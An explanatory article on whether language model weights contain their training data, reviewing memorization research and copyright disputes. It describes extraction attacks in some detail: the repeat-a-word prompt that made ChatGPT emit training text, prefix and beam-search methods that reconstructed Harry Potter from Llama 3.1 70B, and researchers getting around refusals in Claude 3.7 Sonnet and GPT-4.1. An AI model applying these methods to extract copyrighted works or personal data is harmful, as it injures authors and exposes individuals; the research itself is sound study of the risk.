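# Do Model Weights Contain Their Training Data? The Technical Evidence and the Court Rulings

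## What a weights file holds and what "contain" can mean

A generative AI model is a neural network that produces text, images or music of the same kind as its training data. When training ends, the developers keep a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. A large model has billions of them, sometimes trillions. Whether the file also contains the books, photographs and songs used in training is a technical question with legal consequences, because copying a protected work requires the owner's permission unless an exception applies.

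Google says that models do not contain their training data. In September 2023, its copyright counsel, Ana Ramalho, told the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for copyright and patents, that training data "does not 'stay' in the model, as the model does not store copies" (*WIPO Conversations on AI*). In her account, models hold "weights and functions". OpenAI and Google gave the US Copyright Office much the same answer that year, according to The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026).

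Rights holders argue that model weights contain copies of their works. The New York Times's December 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, alleges that the parameters of language models "encode retrievable copies" of many works. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) agrees with the newspaper on this technical point but takes no position on who should win the lawsuit. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) argues that both sides oversimplify. Authors' lawyers describe language models as giant copying machines and the companies' lawyers describe them as stores of "statistical correlations", but the paper finds that the extent of memorization varies by model and by book.

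Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about the word "contain", which can mean at least four things when applied to a weights file.

### From weights to text

A neural network consists of nodes arranged in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one node influences another. To run a language model, a program splits the input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, converts them to numbers and passes them through the layers. The last layer outputs an estimated probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

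The weights usually start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that follows, and changes the weights to make that token a little more probable. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. No step writes the text itself into the file. Whether the weights amount to a copy of a given text depends on how probable training makes each of its tokens, given the tokens before it.

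Cooper and Grimmelmann imagine a model whose training data included many fairy tales. Given the prompt "once upon a", it assigns "time" a probability of 0.95 and spreads the other 0.05 over the rest of the vocabulary, with a little on "midnight" if the data included Poe's "The Raven". A separate procedure then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so it occasionally picks "midnight". Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it favours the most probable token still more. The program adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the network again for the next one. None of these steps changes the weights, so the model holds the same information at any temperature, even one high enough to turn the output into noise.

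A language model can recite a text by assigning a high probability to each successive word. For example, the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* says the Dursleys "were perfectly normal, thank you very much". Many other words could follow "perfectly normal", and "thank" is not the obvious choice. Yet most language models with around seven billion weights produce "thank you very much", according to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*. If each of those four words has a probability of 0.99 given everything before it, a random draw yields all four about 96 times in 100, compared with about 6 times in 100 if each probability is 0.5.

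The contrast grows with length, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model would generate a 50-token passage about once in a quadrillion attempts if each token had a probability of 0.5. At 0.9 per token, the passage's probability is about 0.5%, as Cooper and colleagues calculate, and at 0.99 it is about 60%. Random sampling therefore reproduces a long passage with any regularity only if nearly every token has a probability close to 1. The Atlantic printed a map of such a sequence for Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released for anyone to download. After the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. D", the most probable continuation was the rest of Rowling's sentence.

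This is also why the developers' preferred terms do little to settle whether a model contains its training data. Anthropic, defending a suit by music publishers, told the court that its model's parameters store statistical correlations and not the texts of the training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a correlation can be arbitrarily general or specific. Patterns range from the fact that every frame of 4K video is 3,840 pixels wide to the fact that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of a particular Douglas Adams novel. A model that stores enough patterns as specific as the second has stored the novel.

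### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation and reconstruction

Researchers and lawyers use several terms, sometimes differently, to describe how a model's weights relate to its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer definitions that distinguish the state of the model from the behaviour of its users.

- **Memorization** is the state of a model from which someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data.
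- **Reconstruction** is getting that copy out by any means, which may be a prompt or may be some other operation on the weights.
- **Regurgitation** happens when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it.
- **Extraction** is regurgitation on purpose: the user sets out to obtain the copy and succeeds.

Every extraction is thus a regurgitation, and every regurgitation implies memorization, but not every regurgitation is an extraction, and memorized text may never be regurgitated. Cooper and Grimmelmann draw an analogy to Google Books, whose database holds complete scans while the public sees only snippets of an eighth of a page. Google permanently withholds one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. In their terms, the withheld pages are memorized but never regurgitated.

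The two scholars concede that any threshold for "near-exact" or "substantial" is arbitrary. Experimenters often require an exact match of fifty tokens. In one example, a model given the opening of an encyclopedia-style entry on a sea snail reproduced the next thirty words exactly, then wrote the heading "Description" where the original has "Distribution". This output fails the usual test, so counts of exact matches tend to understate how much a model has memorized.

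Google uses the word "memorization" differently. At the ninth session of the WIPO Conversations, in 2024, Ramalho defined it as the likelihood that someone can make a model produce output resembling its training data. She said that memorization "is not an act of reproduction" and is very different from storing. She added that to get such output, the person prompting must know or suspect that the item was in the training data and must use a purpose-built attack, and that the success rate depends on how often the item appears in the data.

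These conditions affect how often copies come out and for which works, but they are weaker evidence that the weights contain no copy. Duplication explains how a passage gets into the weights. Extraction does not always require prior knowledge of the text. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe an experiment in which ChatGPT, told to repeat a single word forever, eventually output training text unrelated to the prompt. If a prompt contains the first half of an article and the model outputs the second half, something must have made that output likely. Apart from the prompt and the random draws, the only possible source is the weights.

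### Four senses of "contain"

**A readable stored file.** A disk contains a photograph in the most familiar sense. The photograph has its own stretch of bytes, an index records where they are, and a standard program can open it without further information. To show that a model contains a novel in this sense, one would have to find an index in the weights file or a block of numbers that belongs only to that novel. Cooper and Grimmelmann explain that training builds no such index and that a single weight may contribute to many different outputs. No one can query a model for a list of what it has memorized, either. In this sense, Google's statement to WIPO is correct. But the fact that the weights look meaningless proves little, because the bytes of a JPEG image also look meaningless when printed out.

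**A file can contain an item as an encoding from which a decoder recovers it.** In this sense, the file contains the item if some procedure returns it and the information comes from the file, regardless of where that information sits or how many weights share it. The second condition rules out cases where the procedure itself supplies the information. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the Times by arguing that a toothpick infringes its copyright too, because if you measure it from exactly the right point, convert the length to binary and translate that into English, any article will appear. The same method can produce any other text, since all the information is in the measuring instructions and none is in the toothpick.

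Cooper and Grimmelmann ran a small check of the same kind on ChatGPT. They asked it to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek* and then a parody about spices and a diner that they had just made up. It repeated both equally well. Neither result is evidence of memorization. Output counts as evidence if it was not in the prompt, it matches a specific training item, and the model produces no such match for comparable texts outside the training data.

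Failure to recover an item is weaker evidence than success, because the right decoder may not exist yet. The scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE contained writing all along, but they were too fragile to unroll, and scholars have only recently begun to read them, using tomography and machine learning.

The comparison with compression belongs under this sense. The Atlantic describes lossy compression, the principle behind MP3 and JPEG files, as a more accurate account of AI models than the industry's talk of learning. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag accepts the term as computer scientists use it but objects that everyone else will misunderstand it. An MP3 encoder discards the same categories of sound from every song by fixed rules, whereas a language model may retain one book almost word for word and very little of the next, and nobody can reliably predict which.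 Sag is right that one memorized work does not show that the model contains the rest. That limits how far a plaintiff can generalize from a single example, but it does not support a flat denial that the model contains any of them. When someone has recovered a work from the weights, the claim that "the model does not store copies" is true only if "copies" means stored files, because the weights do encode that work.

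**A disposition to produce the item with some probability.** A given prompt might yield a passage in 10% of attempts. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to a jukebox that plays the chosen record half the time and otherwise plays nothing. One would still say the jukebox contains the record. But a monkey at a typewriter also has some chance of producing *A Tale of Two Cities*, so a probability above zero isn't enough. The probability must be far above what one would expect of a model that wasn't trained on that text. It can be measured by repeated sampling or computed from the model's own next-token probabilities.

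A match with the training data does not by itself prove that a model memorized the text. The test is whether a model that never saw the text would also produce it. Stanford AI Lab describes a case from Pythia 6.9B, a research model whose training data is public. Given part of a list of medical abbreviations, the model completed it exactly, and the completion occurred only once in the training data. But a copy of the model saved before training had reached that passage gave the same completion. General familiarity with liver enzymes and their abbreviations had been enough.

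When a model outputs a long, distinctive passage that also appears in its training data, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Carlini (2025) calls the probability "astronomically low" in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*. Carlini, who led several of the first extraction experiments, still puts scare quotes around "inside" when writing about what is inside a model.

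Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Stability AI and Meta, told The Atlantic he was unsure whether it is more accurate to say that the book is in the model or that the model is "a set of instructions" for making a copy on request. The distinction may matter to a court, but it is technically small, since a JPEG is also a set of instructions for drawing a picture. The practical difference is that a JPEG opens without a prompt and gives nearly the same picture every time, while a model needs a prompt and its output often varies. Using greedy decoding and a prompt of a few words removes most of that difference.

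**Mere statistical influence.** In the loosest sense, a model contains a work if the weights would have been slightly different without it. Testing this directly would require comparing two models, one trained with the work and one without. Nearly every work in the training data should meet this standard. Google does not dispute this much; Ramalho spoke of "a representation of, or a learning from, the training data". Such influence can still produce something recognizable. Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce pictures that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 made of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, an English town. The character is unmistakable and may raise separate copyright questions, but no such scene exists in *Star Wars*, and the pictures are not near-copies of any training image. They are examples of generalization, which is most of what makes these models useful.

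### The model and the system around it

People usually use a model through a product such as ChatGPT, which combines the model with other components. What a user sees is therefore poor evidence either that the weights contain a particular text or that they don't.

A chatbot with web search can fetch a news article, place it in the prompt and quote from it. The quotation then comes from the web page, much as the *Star Trek* monologue came from the request to repeat it, so it is not evidence of memorization. A refusal to reproduce a text, in turn, does not prove that the text is absent from the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann list several places where a developer can stop a copy from reaching the user. One filter can reject the request before the model receives it, and another can compare the output with a database of protected works and block a match. Neither filter changes the weights. Developers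 can also train the model further to decline such requests. This training changes the weights, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

Chatbot training also complicates measurement, because a chatbot given half a page of a novel may offer an opinion on it instead of continuing the text as a plain completion model would. Cooper and colleagues therefore test only completion models, and only those with downloadable weights. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can be sure that no search engine supplied the text and no filter removed it.

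## Text extracted from GPT-2 and ChatGPT, 2020 to 2023

### Planted secrets

Researchers first tested language models for memorization by planting text in the training data. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. When they prompted the model with "My social security number is 078-", greedy decoding produced the remaining digits.

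The model's roughly 600,000 weights took up 2.4 megabytes, and the training text compressed to 1.7 megabytes, so the model could in principle have stored all of it. To rule this out, the team rounded the weights until they fit into a quarter of their original space. The model still predicted text almost as well, and the team could still extract a planted string. A model too small to hold all of its training data can therefore still hold a particular string from it exactly.

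The team called the planted strings canaries and devised a measure called exposure. Take the canary "The random number is 281265017". A billion different nine-digit numbers could have stood in that sentence. The experimenters work out how probable the trained model makes each version and sort the versions from most to least probable. The canary's position in the list is its rank, and

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank).

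A canary that the model has learned nothing about will typically rank about halfway down the list, which gives an exposure of 1. First place among a billion gives about 30, the maximum. Each additional point halves the number of guesses needed to reach the canary by working down the list. In this example the canary came first, and the model made it about 15 times more probable than the runner-up, which differed by one digit. A high exposure is hard to explain except by memorization, because no random number is more plausible than another, whereas an ordinary sentence can be probable simply because it is good English.

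The canary's exposure rose while the model was still improving and peaked when it predicted new text best. The effect was therefore not limited to overtraining, in which a model gets worse at predicting new text as it fits its training text more closely. Standard remedies for overtraining did not help. Differential privacy, a training method that caps each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise, cut the canary's exposure from 31 to about 3 or less. But even the best model trained this way had a prediction error about 10% higher than one trained without it.

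Extraction depended heavily on how much other data the model learned from. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails, learned from billions of word sequences. Even after the team inserted a canary 10,000 times, the model made it only about 1,000 times more probable than a random phrase, far too little for extraction. Small models trained on the emails of individual Enron employees leaked much more. The researchers recovered three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers they tested.

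### The GPT-2 extraction

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model can memorize individual passages even if, on average, it predicts new text nearly as well as its training text. Many people still took the small average gap between the two as a sign that large models copied very little. For GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, the gap was only about 10%.

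The researchers first generated three sets of 200,000 samples, each sample 256 tokens long. They gave GPT-2 no prompt for the first two sets. For the second, they started at a high temperature to vary the openings, then lowered it over the first 20 tokens so that random draws would not interrupt a memorized passage. For the third, they prompted GPT-2 with five to ten tokens of text from the web.

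The team then had to find likely copies among the 600,000 samples. They ranked each of the three sets in six ways and picked 100 samples from the top 1,000 of every ranking, for a total of 1,800 candidates. One ranking used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text and is lower when the model gives the text's tokens higher probabilities. Perplexity worked poorly on its own because GPT-2 also gives high probabilities to endless repetition ("I love you. I love you") and to counting from 1 to 100.

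Four of the other rankings therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure: the perplexity of one of two smaller versions of GPT-2, the text's size after compression with the program zlib, or GPT-2's own perplexity on the same text in lower case. If zlib can barely shrink a passage but GPT-2 predicts it easily, GPT-2 may well have memorized it. The last ranking used only the best-predicted stretch of 50 tokens in each sample, to detect copied passages within otherwise new text.

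To confirm the matches, the researchers searched the web for each candidate by hand. OpenAI had never released the training data, but GPT-2's developers checked all 1,800 candidates against it. These checks confirmed 604 distinct memorized passages, about a third of the candidates. The zlib comparison with short web prompts did best, with 67 of its 100 candidates memorized. Plain perplexity without a prompt found 9.

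The 604 examples included 109 news items, 79 log files and error reports, 54 licences and similar notices, and 32 sets of contact details. Most were not the kind of writing that authors sue over. Some continued well beyond the 256 tokens, including a snippet of code that the team extended into an entire file of 1,450 lines.

Both sides of the copyright debate can misuse the figure of 604, which counts only the memorized samples found among the candidates the team checked. GPT-2 may have memorized more, since nobody checked the other 598,200 samples, and Carlini has objected to people citing 604 as the total. The figure also doesn't show that a third of GPT-2's output was copied, because the team chose candidates that looked memorized. A Munich court later drew on the study in a judgment against OpenAI.

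The most telling matches were random strings of characters, because knowing English doesn't help predict them. Carlini and colleagues list nine that each came from a single document in the training data. The rarest, 87 characters long, appeared ten times in its document, and the others appeared between 22 and 311 times. Training went through the whole dataset about 12 times, so even the rarest string came up about 120 times. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents, but this doesn't remove repetition within a document.

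A page of Reddit links in GPT-2's training data, some of them listed many times, gave a rough idea of how often text had to be repeated before the model would reproduce it. In 10,000 attempts, the full-sized GPT-2 produced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version produced none of the tested links.

### Model size, duplication and prefix length

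Such effects were hard to measure properly in GPT-2 because its training data was secret. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead studied GPT-Neo, a family of four models with between 125 million and 6 billion weights, trained on a public 825-gigabyte collection called The Pile. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage they took from The Pile, and counted the passage as extractable if greedy decoding returned exactly those 50 tokens. Their main sample deliberately included a much larger share of heavily repeated passages than a random sample would, so its percentages show how memorization varies but don't measure how much of The Pile the models memorized.

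A tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Larger models are also better at predicting text in general, which might have explained the increase. To check, the team ran the same test on GPT-2, which was not trained on The Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. The GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, a gap too large for general skill at prediction to explain.

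Extraction also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the training data. The models seldom reproduced passages with only a few copies, but the 2.7-billion-weight model completed 53.6% of those with 100 copies when given 150 tokens of prefix. These counts cover only exact copies, and Carlini points out that a passage that appears once may have many near-identical versions elsewhere in the data.

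Longer prefixes also made more of the passages extractable from the largest model, 33% with 50 tokens of prefix and 65% with 450. The weights were the same in both tests, so a failed extraction with a short prompt is poor evidence that a passage is absent. The choice of prompt had earlier made a similar difference with GPT-2, which produced the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159" and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159".

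When the team drew passages at random instead, the rates were much lower. The largest GPT-Neo model completed about 7% of 1,000-token passages. The team estimated from these tests that at least 1% of The Pile could be extracted from that model but not from GPT-2.

A model's size alone does not predict how much it memorizes. Meta trained its OPT models on a dataset that overlapped with The Pile but had duplicates removed. The 66-billion-weight OPT model memorized a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did, although larger OPT models still memorized more than smaller ones. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was careful data preparation or a different mix of text.

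### The ChatGPT extraction

All of these models simply continue a text. ChatGPT had further training, often called alignment training, which teaches a model to answer as an assistant and to decline some requests. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) investigated whether this training removes memorized text.

The researchers showed that one can extract a good deal of training text without having any of it beforehand. They first tested models whose training data is public, but did not use that data to write their prompts. They counted only exact matches with the training data of at least 50 tokens. In a comparison with news articles written after the data was collected, they had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe. Such matches made up 0.16% to 1.4% of the models'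 output. Earlier tests had identified passages that the largest GPT-Neo model had memorized by prompting it with the text that preceded them, and several hundred billion tokens of its output contained 35% of those passages.

At first, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output matched text in a nine-terabyte collection of web data, which the researchers used because OpenAI keeps the real training data secret. A different way of prompting raised the rate about 150-fold. For $200 in fees, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters, including paragraphs from novels, complete poems and personal details. They also searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found matches for 150, compared with 70 in their own collection, so the automatic count was probably too low.

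The researchers also estimated that ChatGPT had memorized at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. If ChatGPT behaved like GPT-Neo, the true amount could be closer to a gigabyte, though this extrapolates from a very different model. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. The technique did not work on the other commercial models they tried.

In a follow-up test, the researchers examined whether alignment training erases memorized text or only hides it. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It gave the correct ending only 3.5% of the time. Under this standard test for memorization, nearly all of the passages would have counted as not memorized, even though ChatGPT had already produced every one. A related model, trained to follow instructions but not to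 hold conversations, completed 75% of them correctly.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that text memorized during the original training survives the later stages of training. The sister model is only indirect evidence for this, because OpenAI has not said exactly how it trained either that model or ChatGPT. But the passages extracted from ChatGPT itself are direct evidence that its weights still encoded them.

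### Were these rare faults?

In January 2024, in its reply to the New York Times lawsuit, OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero". It also said the newspaper may have "intentionally manipulated prompts" and "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI described memorization as "a rare failure of the learning process" that is more common when content appears on many websites (Jane Friedman, *OpenAI hits back at the New York Times*).

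This objection has little bearing on whether the weights contain the passage, unless the passage is already in the prompt. It is relevant to how often ordinary users receive copies, which later researchers tested.

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 3,696 everyday tasks, such as writing a travel blog or a film review. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the chatbots' text was made up of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web. Rates were similar in logs of real conversations. When people wrote short stories or simple explanations for the same prompts, their text overlapped less with the web, and typically not at all.

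The 50-character threshold, however, is only about a quarter to a third of the length that the ChatGPT study required, and some matches were stock phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". About 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus produced one of the longest matches, 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. Telling the models not to copy reduced the average overlap, but matches of 600 to 700 characters still occurred.

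*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three models whose training data is entirely public, so outputs could be checked against it. When prompted with the openings of training documents, the models produced an exact match of at least 50 tokens in 9% to 14% of outputs. With everyday sentences as prompts, the rate was below 1%. With no prompt, it ranged from 2% to 41%, and most of the long matches were licences, code and other boilerplate. None of the three models was a chatbot, so these rates may not apply to products like ChatGPT.

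Passage length greatly affects such results. Barmina and colleagues cite a test from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), in which a model completed 10-token passages from outside its training data about a quarter as often as passages from inside it. With 50-token passages, the rates were 0.02% for those outside the training data and 0.74% for those inside. A short match is therefore weak evidence of memorization, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* warns that claims in litigation sometimes exceed the evidence.

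OpenAI was thus right that ordinary prompts seldom produce long copies, but if it meant that only manipulation produces them, it was wrong. Even extracting a whole book does not always require a trick. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), two of four commercial models continued a book's opening when directly asked to.

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that the risk of verbatim copying from training data is overstated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. The GPT-Neo results also broadly show that such text seldom comes out. But Barmina and colleagues found that 6.6% of the unprompted outputs of Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, contained a passage that occurs only once in the training data. Some of these passages may have near-copies elsewhere in the data, which a search for exact matches would miss.

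## Whole books extracted from Llama 3.1 70B and from commercial models

The experiments with GPT-2, GPT-Neo and ChatGPT measured how much a model had memorized from a large, mixed collection of text. A copyright claim concerns a particular work, and an average over a collection is little evidence about any one book. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues therefore measured memorization book by book, using 200 books and 14 downloadable models. They recovered the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B.

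### Extraction probability

The earlier tests with a prefix and greedy decoding give only a yes or a no, and a single token can decide the result. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that the research model Pythia 12B failed to complete in this way. Given the correct preceding text, every token of the suffix was the model's top choice except the 37th, which was its second choice. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different token at that point, and the output diverged from the original. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

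Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring that chance directly. The extraction probability, p, is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the suffix:

p = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prefix, tokens 1 to 49)

To calculate p, a program runs the complete passage through the model once and records the probability of each actual next token. This avoids the need for thousands of samples. As a check, the team also sampled 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the calculation.

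The same number, p, also determines the chance of success over several attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this to a 50-token suffix, assuming for simplicity that every token has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole suffix (p) | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success |
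|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.871 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 0.5 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ | over 3 quadrillion |

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues selected 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked 100 at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. The sample therefore overrepresents popular books, and the results are not an estimate for Books3 as a whole.

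For each book, a program took the first 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix, and computed p. It then moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 passages this way. They deliberately overlap because outsiders rarely know how a developer split a book for training, and a model may reproduce a passage from one starting point but not from another. The calculation let the model choose each token only from the 40 most probable, a common setting.

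The researchers counted a suffix as extracted if p was at least 0.1% (the third row of the table). They calculated the book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted suffix. For each suffix, they prompted the model with the 50 tokens of real text before it, so high coverage does not mean that the model will reproduce the book from start to finish.

On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized little, with only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 extractable. But coverage of the first Harry Potter book was about 96%, and it remained high when the researchers required higher probabilities, as the table shows. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

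| Model | *Harry Potter*, p of at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p of at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p of at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, 6% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model. The developers trained all three models on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data is a poor predictor of whether a model has memorized it. Size explains only part of the difference between models. These three are similar in size, and newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of similar size. Popular books were memorized most, probably in part because they were duplicated in the training data.

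Most of the books resembled *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2% even in Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers extracted little of the play *M. Butterfly* beyond its copyright notice. But coverage can also be low because the model was prompted with too short a prefix. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. Coverage of other books stayed close to zero however long the prefix was.

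The requirement of an exact match also lowers the figures. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Llama 1 13B produced the exact suffix with a probability of 14%, but counting two slightly different versions raised the total to 36%. For OLMo 2 32B, tested on Wikipedia articles, allowing small differences raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

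### The whole of *Harry Potter* from its opening words

High coverage throughout a book suggested that a model might be able to continue from one passage to the next without being given more of the text. To test this, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once, in this case eight, and extends the most probable ones. It can therefore still reproduce a passage when one token is only the model's second choice, which caused greedy decoding to fail in the Pythia example. The program generated 50 tokens at a time and added them to the prompt. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest text, so from then on the model was continuing only its own output.

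The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. After light clean-up of the formatting, the copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Most differences were in spacing, capital letters and italics. The model occasionally wrote "Mom" for "Mum" or skipped a one-line paragraph. Beam search involves no random draws, so repeating the procedure with the same settings should produce the same text.

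The researchers gave the model a little help. It tended to signal the end of the text when it finished a chapter, so the program replaced that signal with the next chapter heading. They also tried a few settings before finding one that worked. Neither step supplied any of the novel's prose, which can only have come from the weights. Cooper and colleagues stress that this is an extreme case and that this method would not extract most of the books they tested.

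Hayes and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, state in a footnote that models do not "contain" bitwise copies of their training data. Extracting *Harry Potter* does not contradict this, but it shows that the weights file encodes the novel and that a standard decoding method can recover it.

### Commercial models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because of their further training and filters against copying. For *Extracting books from production language models*, researchers tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and asked for the exact continuation. If the reply was roughly right, they kept asking the model to continue, without supplying any more text from the book.

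Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, but the researchers first had to get around safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and appeared in the same order. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
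|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers extracted more from it when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, so at least part of the gap between GPT-4.1 and the other models is due to refusals.

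*Harry Potter* was again an exception, since most runs on the eleven copyrighted books the researchers tried recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Grok 3 produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 also paraphrased a scene from that book, with the same characters and events, which the researchers did not count.

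They also tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training data cutoffs for all four models, and none of the models continued its opening correctly. That is expected for an unseen book, but it is limited evidence because none of them continued the opening of *The Duchess War* either, a 2012 novel that is in Books3 and that the models may well have seen. The length of the passages the models did reproduce is stronger evidence, because guessing could not plausibly produce 9,000 nearly exact words.

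### How much the prompt supplied

The prompts contained at most a couple of sentences of *Harry Potter*, so the recovered text cannot have come from them. With some other extraction methods, the prompt may contain much more of the text being extracted.

In one method, a program searches for a prompt, however odd, that makes a model output a chosen sentence. If the prompt is shorter than the sentence, the experimenters conclude that the model had memorized the sentence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* describes using this method on Llama 2 13B to obtain a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." The method also produced a sentence of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Meta trained the model. The method therefore cannot show that the model memorized Gretzky's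 line, though the model may well have done so.

A model can also complete a passage it has never seen if the prompt leaves too little to complete. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examined tests that check whether a model has already seen the problems in a mathematics benchmark. When given 80% of a problem that was too new for them to have seen, models completed the rest exactly 8.6% of the time. This rate is approximate because it comes from only 60 such problems. The paper recommends supplying no more than 60% of a problem and leaving at least 15 words to complete. The Llama study was within both limits, since it supplied half of each 100-token passage and left 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

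*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) shows how much the method can affect the reported share of a book that a model reproduces. The study trained three models further on some books and tested them on others, asking each model 100 times to write out a passage from a summary of it. By the study's own measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of the test books.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that this measure is invalid. It counts any match of five words or more, anywhere in the book, and pools the matches from all the attempts. The summaries also give the model the names, the events in order, and some of the original wording. The researchers removed five-word phrases that a match shared with the summary, but a model can still rebuild a sentence from words scattered through the summary. In Cooper's invented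 example, a summary mentions Frodo, "his companion Sam" and a plan "to go down to the marsh". A model that then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" might match eight words of the book without having memorized them.

The study's own results give the objection some support. In 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output contained a match of more than 20 words with the passage it was supposed to reproduce. Cooper, who led the Llama study, has a stake in how the field measures memorization, but also accepts that the longest matches, up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction. A test of the whole procedure on books published after the models' training is still missing.

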